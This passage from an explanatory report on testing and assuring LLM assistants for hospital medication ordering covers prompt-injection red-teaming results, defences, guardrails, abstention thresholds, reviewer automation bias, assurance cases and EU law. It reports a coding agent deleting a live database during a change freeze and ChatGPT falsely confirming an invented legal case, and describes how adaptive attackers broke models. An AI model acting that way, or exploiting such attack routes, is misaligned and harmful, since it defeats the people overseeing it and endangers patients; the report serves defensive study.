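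In Anthropic's own tests, the success rate of attacks depended heavily on the attacker. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade, for longer and on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same scenarios. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The last column gives the results with a filter that checks what tools return before the model acts on it.

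| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

The share of attempts that Opus 5 resisted fell from 97% to 9%, although the model had not changed. The filter then stopped four-fifths of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario.

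The averages also hide large differences between scenarios, so testers should report results for each scenario. If every attempt by the earlier attacker on Opus 5 had the same independent 2.68% chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario would break practically all 40 scenarios, but the attacker broke only 27.

Adaptive testing revealed a weakness that Gray Swan's fixed benchmark had missed. When a filter detects a possible cybersecurity request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers in place of Fable 5.1, as it does for Fable 5. This made no difference to security on the benchmark. Against Shade, a stronger, adaptive attacker, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success. That is encouraging for Fable 5.1, but Gray Swan had trained Shade against earlier Claude models, so its attacks may have suited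 Opus 4.8 better.

Anthropic considers this test much harsher than real conditions, because Shade trained on the same scenarios it was tested on and real attackers risk detection with every attempt. Dziemian and colleagues similarly describe their contest as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, since participants could see the whole conversation before attacking. OpenAI's results cast doubt on that description, because GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios on a copy of the contest, compared with 13% for human attackers. A test can underestimate what a better attacker could do even when it gives attackers more information than they would really have.

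### Lowering the rate or limiting the damage

Some defences make attacks less likely to succeed. Others limit what a successful attack can do, and only these can offer a guarantee.

| Defence | Effect | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Training against attacks | Fewer attacks succeed | Possible extra refusals |
| Filters | Fewer attacks succeed | Harmless documents blocked or delayed |
| Approval by a person | Fewer attacks succeed, if the person notices | Staff time |
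| Limited permissions | The attacker can't use powers the assistant lacks | The assistant can do fewer tasks |
| Separating untrusted text | Hidden instructions can't reach the part that acts | Some useful information doesn't reach it either |

Training models to resist prompt injection has become much more effective. After OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol on GPT-Red's attacks, the model failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. One class of attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against Sol. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no increase in needless refusals. However, because Sol was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, the 0.05% failure rate is weak evidence of how well it would resist an attacker using different methods.

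Combining filters also helps. Anthropic's "auto mode" checks both the model's inputs and the actions it is about to take. With auto mode on, none of 1,100 attack attempts on Fable 5.1 in a web browser succeeded, but people had developed those attacks against an older model and had not adapted them to auto mode.

Conventional software enforces limits on permissions, whatever the model writes. If the assistant's account can't send email, no hidden instruction can make it email a patient's record to a criminal. David C recommends that while a model is processing text from somebody, it should have no more privileges than that person has. This rule came out of an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista.

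The invented hospital could apply the rule to medication lists in three steps:

1. A model with no tools and no access to records reads the list. It can output only drug names chosen from the hospital's drug list, numbers for the dose, and a frequency from a short menu.
2. A conventional program rejects anything that doesn't fit this form, and labels the rest as the patient's unconfirmed statement.
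3. The assistant that drafts orders receives the labelled entries and never sees the original document. The ordering software won't accept an opioid from an unconfirmed entry until a pharmacist has checked with the previous prescriber.

A hidden instruction could still make the first model add morphine to the list. But patients can already get morphine added by lying about what they take, and the pharmacist's check covers both cases. The instruction could not make the model open another patient's record or change an existing order, because the model has no means of doing either.

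This design loses information. A patient may have written "stopped this one because of a rash" beside a drug, and the form has no room for the remark. If the hospital receives 60 lists a day and staff must read the remarks on a quarter of them, at two minutes a list, the design adds half an hour of work a day, which is small for this task. For an assistant meant solely to act on long letters from outside doctors, the same separation might remove most of its value.

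Permissions also have to be narrow in practice. An assistant that can read only the current patient's record is safer than one that can search all of them, but it can't list which patients on the ward take warfarin. The hospital could provide that list through an ordinary report instead. The Princeton researchers consider a way to undo changes especially important where an assistant must make them without a person's approval. Staff can restore a cancelled appointment, but they can't undo a dose that a nurse has already given.

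### What a security requirement can promise

A hospital cannot honestly require its assistant to resist every attack, because no test could show that it does. Nasr and colleagues observe that the most an evaluation can do to support a defence is try to break it and fail. The hospital's earlier requirement, that an outside team fail to break the assistant in ten working days of attempts, can be tested. But the results from Shade show that it is incomplete, because the verdict on the same assistant could depend on the team's skill.

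A better requirement has three parts. The first limits the consequences of an attack by requiring that no outside document can cause the assistant to place or change an order, open another patient's record, or send data out of the hospital. Engineers can check this without devising attacks on the model. They inspect the permissions, then replace the model with a program that attempts every forbidden action and confirm that the surrounding software blocks each one.

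The second part should state how much effort the attackers made, giving the team's experience, the time it spent, the number of attempts and the automated tools it used. The team should have a full description of the defences and a copy of the assistant to practise on. In the hospital's test, an attack would succeed if the assistant drafted an order that followed a hidden instruction, even if a pharmacist would have caught it. A program should inspect the drafts and count the successes, because judge models can also be manipulated. If the team fails, the hospital can claim only that the assistant withstood that much effort.

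The third part is a time limit for responding to attacks. Attackers will find methods that the team did not, so the hospital might require that staff can switch off document reading within 15 minutes of a suspected attack and that the supplier provides a fix within five working days. OpenAI follows a similar cycle with Atlas, in which automated attackers look for new methods and engineers release defences against them. The hospital would add each new attack to its tests and run the whole set again before switching document reading back on. While it is off, nurses would have to type in the medication lists themselves, so the hospital should check that the wards have enough staff.

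## Catching failures after deployment

If the invented assistant just meets its limit of 2 wrong answers in 1,000, it will still give about four wrong answers a day. The hospital can put checks between the model and the patient to catch some of them, and keep records that help it discover others. In the order an output meets them, the layers are:

| Layer | What it catches | What it misses | Sign that the layer is failing |
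|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic check | Breaches of a written rule, such as a dose above the maximum | Errors that no rule describes | Deliberate breaches get through in a test |
| Guardrail model | Forbidden or dangerous text in many wordings | New attacks; wrong doses that look ordinary | Staff complain about blocked questions, or the number of blocks changes suddenly |
| Abstention | Answers that the model rates as doubtful | Confident mistakes | Audits find more errors among confident answers |
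| Human review | Errors that a reader can recognise from the evidence on screen | Plausible errors, especially rare ones | Reviewers approve planted errors, or approve drafts faster than they can read them |
| Logs and incident response | Failures that got past everything else | Failures that nobody notices | Staff can't reconstruct a known incident |

### Rules and look-ups

A deterministic check is a conventional program that applies fixed rules, so the same output always gets the same result. The program that blocks daily methotrexate orders is one example. A related safeguard looks up facts before the model writes, so the model has less to make up.

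*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested such a look-up at a Shanghai hospital, where a language model checked doctors' prescriptions for mistakes. For each drug, a program found the matching code in a database of 583 entries taken from package inserts and copied the official doses and warnings into the prompt. The model made false statements about 42 of 213 prescriptions without the look-up and 10 with it. Eight of those 10 concerned interactions between drugs, perhaps because the model still had to combine the separate entries.

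If a drug has no matching entry in the database, the software flags it for the pharmacist to review by hand. This is sensible, but the study didn't test it because the database covered every drug in the sample. The invented hospital could test this by deleting a few drugs from a copy of its list and asking about them. The Shanghai system also had no access to kidney tests, so a standard dose for a patient with failing kidneys would have looked correct.

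### Guardrail models

Guardrails can use keyword lists, small classifiers trained to detect one kind of problem, or a second language model that judges the text. *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes keyword lists as fast and transparent but easy to evade with new attacks. A language model can recognise a request for a fatal dose in many phrasings, but attackers who study the model can get past it too. The survey lists combining several controls as an open problem.

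Guardrails can also block good work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgements by language models checking compliance tasks. When the work came with an elaborate record of its steps, the checkers did not miss more errors, but some confidently rejected correct work. Adding one label removed part of the effect. Testing accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem, because the checkers could still tell good work from bad and had only become more inclined to reject work. The hospital should therefore track how many acceptable drafts a guardrail blocks, as well as how many bad ones.

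### Choosing a confidence threshold

An assistant abstains when it passes a question to a person instead of answering. Suppose that the invented assistant would get 20 of its 2,000 daily questions wrong if it answered them all, which is five times the limit. Testers ask it to rate its confidence and sort a typical day's answers:

| Stated confidence | Questions | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 99% or more | 1,400 | 1 |
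| 95% to 99% | 400 | 4 |
| 80% to 95% | 150 | 6 |
| Below 80% | 50 | 9 |

The hospital can then see what each threshold would cost, at five minutes of a pharmacist's time per question:

| Threshold | Answers given | Errors passed | Share of answers wrong | Sent to a pharmacist | Pharmacists' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 20 | 1.00% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 1,950 | 11 | 0.56% | 50 | 4 hours |
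| 95% | 1,800 | 5 | 0.28% | 200 | 17 hours |
| 99% | 1,400 | 1 | 0.07% | 600 | 50 hours |

Only the 99% threshold meets the limit of 0.2%, but it would take pharmacists 50 hours a day, which few hospitals could spare. A compromise is to require 99% confidence for questions about doses and 95% for the rest. If 100 of the 400 questions in the second band concern doses, and those 100 include three of the band's four errors, the assistant would answer 1,700 questions and make two errors, or 0.12%. Pharmacists would receive the other 300 questions, which would take them 25 hours.

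The human review workload depends heavily on how well the confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's.

Abstention can't catch the one daily error that the assistant makes with at least 99% confidence. Pharmacists can watch for such errors by auditing 50 randomly chosen confident answers each day. They would find about one error a month. If they started finding one every three days, that would mean the confidence ratings had become much less reliable.

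### More checks, fewer answers

At the 95% threshold, the assistant withholds 200 answers, of which 185 were right. Of the answers it still gives, 99.7% are right, up from 99%, but it gives fewer right answers overall, 1,795 instead of 1,980. Withholding an answer does not correct it, so any correction is up to the pharmacists.

InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* reports the same pattern in a benchmark of six kinds of check on model-generated records. Voting and self-correction withheld doubtful records but did not recover accuracy. Engineers gained more by replacing the model's text with deterministic look-ups. InfoQ recommends tracking yield, the amount of usable output, and improving the first extraction step before adding checks. For the hospital, this would mean making sure the assistant finds the right entry in the drug list before paying for a second model to judge its answers.

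### Watching the model's internal states

A model's stated confidence is only one possible warning sign. LUNA, the 2023 tool that Song and colleagues built to detect abnormal behaviour, looked for others in the model's internal calculations. It worked in six steps:

1. Run the model on examples and record its hidden states, the numbers that its layers compute for each token. A small Llama model produces 131,072 of them per token.
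2. Compress these numbers with principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the main patterns of variation.
3. Group similar states together.
4. Count how often the model moves from each group to each of the others. The frequencies give a Markov chain, a simplified model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one.
5. Attach a score to each group, such as the average truthfulness of the answers that passed through it. For adversarial or unfamiliar inputs, use the probability of each move instead.
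6. Trace the path of a new answer through the groups, average the scores along it, and flag the answer if the average is abnormal.

In one example, a model wrongly answered that water vapour is denser than air. The average score along its path was 0.04, which marked the answer as abnormal, and the path entered an abnormal state at the word "denser".

Song and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random abnormal case as more suspicious than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. For adversarial inputs, LUNA reached 0.83 with its best settings, but the averages for the two models tested were 0.59 and 0.62. Those averages exclude settings that did not distinguish normal from abnormal cases to a statistically significant degree. A hospital would need a large set of labelled examples to find good settings, and could not use LUNA on a commercial model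 whose internals it can't access.

Many later methods in *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* change a model's internal states instead of only monitoring them. For example, engineers can add or subtract a pattern of activity associated with a concept while the model writes. Other methods try to remove unwanted knowledge, but testers can sometimes recover it with adversarial questions. All these methods need the same access as LUNA, so only the supplier can apply them to a commercial model.

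### How often reviewers catch errors

Most organisations rely heavily on people to catch failures the software misses. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems, in which 74% depended mainly on human evaluation and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

The invented hospital assumed that its pharmacists would catch 19 out of 20 dangerous drafts. In the Shanghai study, two junior pharmacists working without the model found only 34 of 62 inappropriate prescriptions, or 55%. If the hospital's pharmacists did no better, a dangerous draft from an assistant at the safety limit would get past them about every 220 days, instead of every five and a half years. The comparison is rough, because most of the Shanghai errors were drugs that didn't suit the diagnosis, and senior pharmacists might find more.

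With the model's alerts, the pharmacists found 61 of the 62 and took half as long. But the model had flagged all 62, so the study could not show what pharmacists do when a model misses something. Liu and colleagues warn that busy pharmacists may check orders without an alert less carefully. The pharmacists also accepted 5 of the model's 15 false alarms.

In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) tested whether pharmacists catch errors that an image-recognition program misses. Thirty American pharmacists compared photographs of filled pill bottles with reference images, with and without the program's help. Without help, they caught 81.2% of misfilled bottles. When the program wrongly approved a bottle, pharmacists who saw only its verdict caught 76.7% of the errors, and those who also saw its uncertainty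 caught 83.3%. Each pharmacist saw only two wrongly approved bottles, so the gap between the two groups is two decisions out of 30 and may be chance. The evidence on false alarms is stronger. Pharmacists accepted 94.6% of correctly filled bottles without help, but only 81.2% when the program wrongly rejected the bottle without showing its uncertainty.

Citations can make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered dermatology questions, looked at a model's answer and its sources, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When a doctor was right and the model was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of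 23 if one did. The doctors themselves judged whether a source supported the model, and some may have seen support because the answer had already convinced them. Still, the invented hospital can't assume that a link to the drug list will help a pharmacist notice a wrong dose.

### When the system is usually right

Reviewers who have seen many correct outputs may stop looking for mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The radiologists relied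 heavily on the suggestions after the run of correct ones, but the experiment had no comparison group that saw early mistakes, so it can't show how much the run contributed.

People also supervise agents less closely as they use them more. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on Anthropic's study of its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let it act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users did so more often. This is reasonable if they have learnt which tasks are safe, but a user's confidence is poor evidence that the agent's work is correct. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. They often missed the defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran only generic checks or misread the evidence. *AI Agents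 Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes similar shortcuts among experienced developers, who assume that an agent will follow its stated plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests.

People sometimes rely on AI too little rather than too much. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found people ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice, although this depended a good deal on the context. In the paper's own question-answering experiment, people missed useful help on 3.9% of opportunities and followed wrong answers on 1.7%.

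### Making review work better

Training users does not by itself ensure that they catch a model's errors. NEJM Clinician describes a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received flawed suggestions from ChatGPT did significantly worse than those who received error-free ones.

A warning attached to each case may help more. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was wrong in three. Doctors who also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light signal based on ratings by three models scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't, although the true gain could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

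What reviewers see first also matters, particularly for questions on which the assistant abstains. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gave people 122 questions about which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right, but did not significantly raise it when the model was wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several ways of helping people check facts, again on cases with low confidence. Showing the evidence while hiding the model's verdict was the only method that helped when the model was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% in the first case and stayed about the same in the second. When the hospital's assistant abstains, the pharmacist's screen should therefore show the relevant entry in the drug list but not the answer the assistant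 would have given.

The hospital could measure its pharmacists' catch rate by slipping one dangerous draft a day into their queue, with software that prevents the order from taking effect. If they caught 90 of the first 100, their true catch rate would probably be between 83% and 94%, below the 95% that the hospital assumed. Regular planted errors might also keep the pharmacists alert.

### Logs and incident response

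When checks miss a failure, staff need a record of the request, the documents the model read, its answer, and the versions of the model, instructions and drug list. They also need the results of each check and the name of whoever approved the order. InfoQ's *Engineering on Shifting Ground* describes projects in healthcare, financial compliance and employee onboarding that include tamper-evident decision records, in which any later change would be detectable.

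Suppose a pharmacist discovers on Friday that someone entered a wrong maximum dose on Monday. The duty manager stops the system from answering dose questions, and an engineer searches the log for every answer that used the entry. Pharmacists then contact the wards, starting with patients who have already received the drug. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that restoring a system can leave the external consequences of an error in place, and that a wrong result can spread if the system stores and reuses it. Besides correcting the entry, the hospital should therefore check whether anyone copied the dose into a patient's record. Afterwards, testers add the case to the questions they run before every release.

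### Retesting after a change

A system needs retesting when its model or instructions change, but ordinary variation between runs can look like a decline. In *LLM regression testing*, Arnob (2026) ran the same model on the same 150 maths problems ten times at temperature 0.7. Accuracy ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%, and 22% of the pairs of runs differed by at least three percentage points. A team that rejected any update whose score fell by three points could therefore reject one that had no effect on accuracy.

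Arnob avoided such false alarms by comparing runs question by question, which flagged none of the pairs. In this kind of comparison, testers count the answers that the new version breaks and the ones it fixes. If the versions are equally good, the two counts should be similar. If an update to the invented assistant broke 30 answers and fixed 12, the probability that so many breakages happened by chance would be less than 1%.

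The hospital should write its rollback rule before it sees the results. The rule might be:

1. Run the old and new versions on the same 3,000 questions and 500 past orders. Reject the new one if it breaks significantly more answers than it fixes, or if it drafts any dangerous order that the old version got right.
2. For the first 1,000 drafts after release, pause if pharmacists find one dangerous draft and restore the old version if they find a second.
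3. Let the duty pharmacist do either without waiting for a meeting.

An assistant exactly at the limit of 1 dangerous draft in 10,000 has about a 10% chance of producing at least one in the first 1,000, but only about a 0.5% chance of producing two or more. So one dangerous draft could be bad luck, but two are a strong reason to return to the previous version. To be able to do that, the hospital has to keep the old instructions and drug list and make sure that the supplier will keep the old model available. Otherwise, it can only switch drafting off.

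Usage can also change while the system stays the same. With the failure rates in the earlier example, the assistant would exceed its 0.2% limit if drafts replaced stock questions and grew to about 10% of requests. The hospital can set an alarm for that share without running a new test, but it needs new tests if staff start asking kinds of questions that the old tests didn't cover.

### Five public failures

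Each of these cases points to a requirement or layer that was missing:

| Case | Failure | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Air Canada, 2024 ruling | A chatbot offered a refund that the airline's policy ruled out | A check of answers about refunds against the current policy |
| New York City, 2024 | The city's chatbot for businesses advised that employers could take a share of workers' tips, which is illegal | Expert review of its answers before launch |
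| *Mata v. Avianca*, 2023 | Lawyers filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented | A look-up of every citation in a legal database |
| Replit, 2025 | A coding agent deleted a user's live database during a freeze on changes | Permissions that enforced the freeze |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | An older model took over in the middle of test tasks, and only a separate log entry recorded it | A record, attached to each answer, of which model wrote it |

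In *Mata*, one of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that it was. Asking the same model again is a weak check, because whatever caused the first error may cause it again. In the Replit case, the user had told the agent not to change anything, but it still could. Replit's chief executive then announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

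### What incident databases can show

Public databases of AI incidents collect cases like these, largely from news reports. They are a good source of ideas for hazard analyses and tests because they show that a kind of failure happens. They can't be used to work out how often it happens, because they rarely record how many times people used the system without trouble. A product with 40 reported failures in 10 million answers has four times as many reports as one with 10 in 100,000, but one twenty-fifth the reported failure rate. This comparison also assumes that users of both products report the same share of failures. News coverage favours dramatic cases and famous companies, and a rise in reports may reflect more use or more attention.

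Counts by cause also depend on how researchers classify the reports. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) used a language model to label incidents that involved over-reliance. Its instructions excluded most deepfake scams and cases in which an AI system simply made an error. The model may also have mislabelled some incidents.

Published research offers even less for pharmacies. *The Risks to Patients Associated with Using Artificial Intelligence Tools* reviewed 1,733 papers and found 265 that discussed risks to patients, but these described potential harms, not actual ones. The invented hospital therefore has to measure its own failure rate. If pharmacists audited 500 randomly chosen answers a month and found six failures among the 6,000 checked in a year, the estimated rate would be 0.1%. That would be just enough evidence to claim with 95% confidence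 that the true rate was below 0.2%, provided that the assistant and the mix of questions had stayed the same all year.

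## Deciding whether the evidence is enough for safety-critical use

The invented hospital now has test results for its assistant, a measured rate at which its pharmacists catch errors, and records from daily use. Drafting medication orders is a safety-critical use, one in which a failure can kill, injure or cause severe damage. Somebody therefore has to judge whether the evidence as a whole justifies allowing it. Engineers in the nuclear, rail and defence industries often organise that judgement as an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use.

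### An assurance case for the assistant

An assurance case starts with a top-level claim about the system in its intended use. The people making the case break this claim into sub-claims that would establish it if they were all true, and keep going until they can support each one directly with evidence. They also look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or the reasoning behind it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) separates defeaters that suggest a claim is false from those that only weaken the grounds for it. If the same assistant produced a dangerous draft at another hospital, that would suggest that a claim of safety is false. If the pharmacists who marked the test drafts turned out to work for the supplier, the claim might still be true, but their marks would be weaker evidence for it.

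Suppose the hospital's top claim is that a dangerous draft reaches a ward at most once every five years on average. A short case might look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital knows which errors in a draft could kill or permanently harm | Hazard analysis by doctors and pharmacists | They may have missed a kind of error |
| At most 1 draft in 10,000 contains such an error | 46,000 past requests replayed without a dangerous draft | Future requests may differ from past ones |
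| Pharmacists catch 95% of dangerous drafts | They caught 90 of 100 planted errors | The result is below the claim, and real errors may be harder to spot |
| Hidden instructions can't reach the model that drafts orders | Inspection of permissions, and a test in which a program attempts every forbidden action | Somebody may later connect a new source of documents |
| The assistant in use is the version the testers tried | Version records and repeated tests | The supplier may change the model without notice |

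The pharmacists' catch rate is the weakest part of the argument. The hospital had estimated that one dangerous draft would reach a ward every five and a half years, assuming pharmacists catch 95% of them. The measured rate is 90%, which means one every 2.7 years, so the top claim fails.

The hospital could extend the program that blocks daily methotrexate orders so that it also blocks other obvious errors. Stopping half of all dangerous drafts would return the interval to five and a half years only if pharmacists still caught 90% of the rest. Of every 100 dangerous drafts, they now miss 10. If the 50 that the program blocks are all ones they would have caught anyway, the same 10 still get through. The hospital would have to plant errors that the program lets through and measure the catch rate again.

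### How sure is sure enough?

Even a case without an obvious gap can leave a lot of doubt. If a case rests on five sub-claims and reviewers are 95% sure of each, the probability that all five are true could be as low as 75%, because the doubts can add up.

Several methods are meant to express this confidence as a number. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes one that counts how many of the recorded defeaters have been resolved. If the hospital lists five and resolves three, it writes 3|5. The score is easy to inflate, since the hospital could add 15 trivial defeaters, resolve them all and report 18|20 without learning anything about its pharmacists. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of such manipulation and proposes recording a reason, a severity and the underlying assumptions for each defeater, including dismissed ones.

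Assessors can also compare how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if a rival claim were true. Suppose testers replay only 5,000 requests and find no dangerous drafts. An assistant that fails once in 10,000 drafts, which is the limit, would produce this result 61% of the time, and one that fails once in 1,000 would do so 0.7% of the time. The result is therefore strong evidence against the worse assistant. But an assistant that fails once in 5,000 drafts, twice the limit, would produce it 37% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence against that failure rate.

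Neither method determines how much confidence the hospital needs. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied this kind of weighing to an argument that an advanced model would not help people carry out cyberattacks. It found that the underlying framework sets no confidence threshold and leaves practitioners to choose one based on the system and the risks of deploying it. The hospital should therefore write down its threshold, and the name of the person who will apply it, before the evidence arrives.

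### The charge of confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, who developed the hazard analysis method STPA, has long criticised assurance cases because the people who write them set out to show that a system is safe. People with that aim tend to notice supporting evidence and explain away the rest, whereas hazard analysts start by asking how the system could kill someone.

In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for more than 30 years, and had missed serious fire hazards. A hospital that has already paid for a language model assistant and trained its staff to use it could make the same mistake.

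Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, acknowledge that confirmation bias is a natural concern. They consider outside reviewers a good defence, but note that reviewers usually look at a case only occasionally, mostly towards the end. They want a case's authors to search for defeaters throughout and document the search, just as safety engineers keep a hazard log. They also suggest a countercase, a full argument that the top claim is false.

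The reply is good but incomplete. The countercase is its most useful part, because someone assigned to show that the assistant is unsafe has a reason to look for evidence of problems. The hospital could give that task to a senior pharmacist who had no part in choosing the assistant. Documenting doubts gives less protection when the same team writes and dismisses them. Under that arrangement, the Nimrod safety case could have been longer and still missed the fire hazards.

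### What a proof can cover

Engineers can prove some sub-claims instead of relying on samples and judgement. Verification checks whether software meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification meets the need. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check whether software meets its specification for every possible input.

The hospital's methotrexate program is small enough to prove this kind of property. It receives a drug code, a dose and a frequency, and engineers want to prove that it rejects every order with methotrexate's code and a frequency above once a week. They translate the program and the property into logic, and a tool called a solver searches for an input that would break the property. If the solver shows that no such input exists, the property holds for all orders, including ones no tester would have thought of.

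The proof doesn't show whether the rule is the right one. Two doctors could each order a weekly dose, one for Monday and one for Thursday, and the program would accept both without breaking the rule. It would also block a cancer patient's order if the treatment called for more frequent doses. Finding these problems requires validation by people who know how wards use the drug.

Engineers have also proved properties of small neural networks. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues studied networks of about 300 neurons each, built for a drone collision-avoidance system. They proved, for example, that one network would advise a sharp right turn whenever another aircraft was near and approaching from the left. Language models are harder to verify, partly because they have billions of parameters. A proof also requires an exact statement of what the network should do. The researchers could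 write one for the drone networks, which had a handful of numerical inputs and five possible outputs, but nobody can write one for good advice on medicines.

One way around this is to have the model produce output that can be checked. Suppose a patient needs six drugs by infusion, and some of them must never run through the same line together. A language model could propose a timetable, and a short verified program could confirm that no two incompatible drugs overlap, however the model arrived at the timetable. The guarantee covers only overlaps, so a timetable that left out a drug would pass unless the program checked for that too.

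### Keeping the model out of the fatal decision

Designers of safety-critical systems usually either put a simple verified check after the model, as with methotrexate, or don't let the model make the dangerous decision. According to *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026), an article by the law firm McGuireWoods, the American company UpDoc announced in June 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared software that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. UpDoc called it the first medical software with patient-facing language models.

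The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc describes a system in which a clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose target and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports glucose readings by typing, by voice or from a connected meter, and a "Conversation Service" helps the patient follow the plan. A conventional calculation then applies the clinician's rule. The FDA also approved a list of future changes, provided that the dosing logic stays deterministic, updated software passes every test, and readings from a new source exactly match the values a patient would have entered by hand.

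This design shifts much of the danger to data entry. If a patient said "fifty" and the software recorded 150, the calculation would correctly apply the rule to the wrong reading and might raise the patient's insulin dose when their glucose was already too low. Showing the reading on a screen and asking the patient to confirm it would help.

The FDA lists no clinical study for the clearance. It accepted a comparison with an existing insulin product, software documentation, and studies in which patients and clinicians completed the critical tasks safely. This evidence is reasonable support for the product's fixed calculation, but it would be poor support for a language model that chose the dose.

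The invented hospital could copy this arrangement. The doctor would pick the drug and the reason for it, a program would calculate the dose from the drug list and the latest kidney test, and the assistant would explain the result and answer questions. The hospital would lose the convenience of a complete draft written from a doctor's note, but its assurance case would no longer depend on how often a language model gets a dose wrong.

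### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its strictest duties on high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if its use is on a list, which includes the triage of emergency patients, or if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs outside assessment. European law generally requires this assessment for software that informs decisions about treatment. An assistant that drafts orders would therefore probably be high-risk, while one that only reports stock would not.

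Article 9 requires the provider, the organisation that develops a system or puts it into service under its own name, to run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. The provider has to:

1. identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights;
2. estimate them both for the intended use and for foreseeable misuse;
3. add whatever monitoring reveals after release;
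4. adopt measures that bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level.

It must also test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to its purpose. The hospital's limit of 1 dangerous draft in 10,000, with 99% confidence, is one such threshold.

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to reach appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life. In the instructions for use, the provider must state the system's accuracy and how it was measured. The system must withstand errors and faults as far as possible, perhaps with a backup, and resist attackers who try to change its outputs, including by poisoning data or manipulating inputs.

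Neither article contains a number. The Act leaves the provider to decide what is "appropriate" or "acceptable", and technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. Once the EU has published a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the law that the standard covers.

Those standards are late. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the European Commission asked two standards bodies for them in May 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, appeared only in October 2026. The others, including those on risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, were still in development.

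Legislators cited the delay when they postponed the high-risk duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. The new dates are:

| High-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

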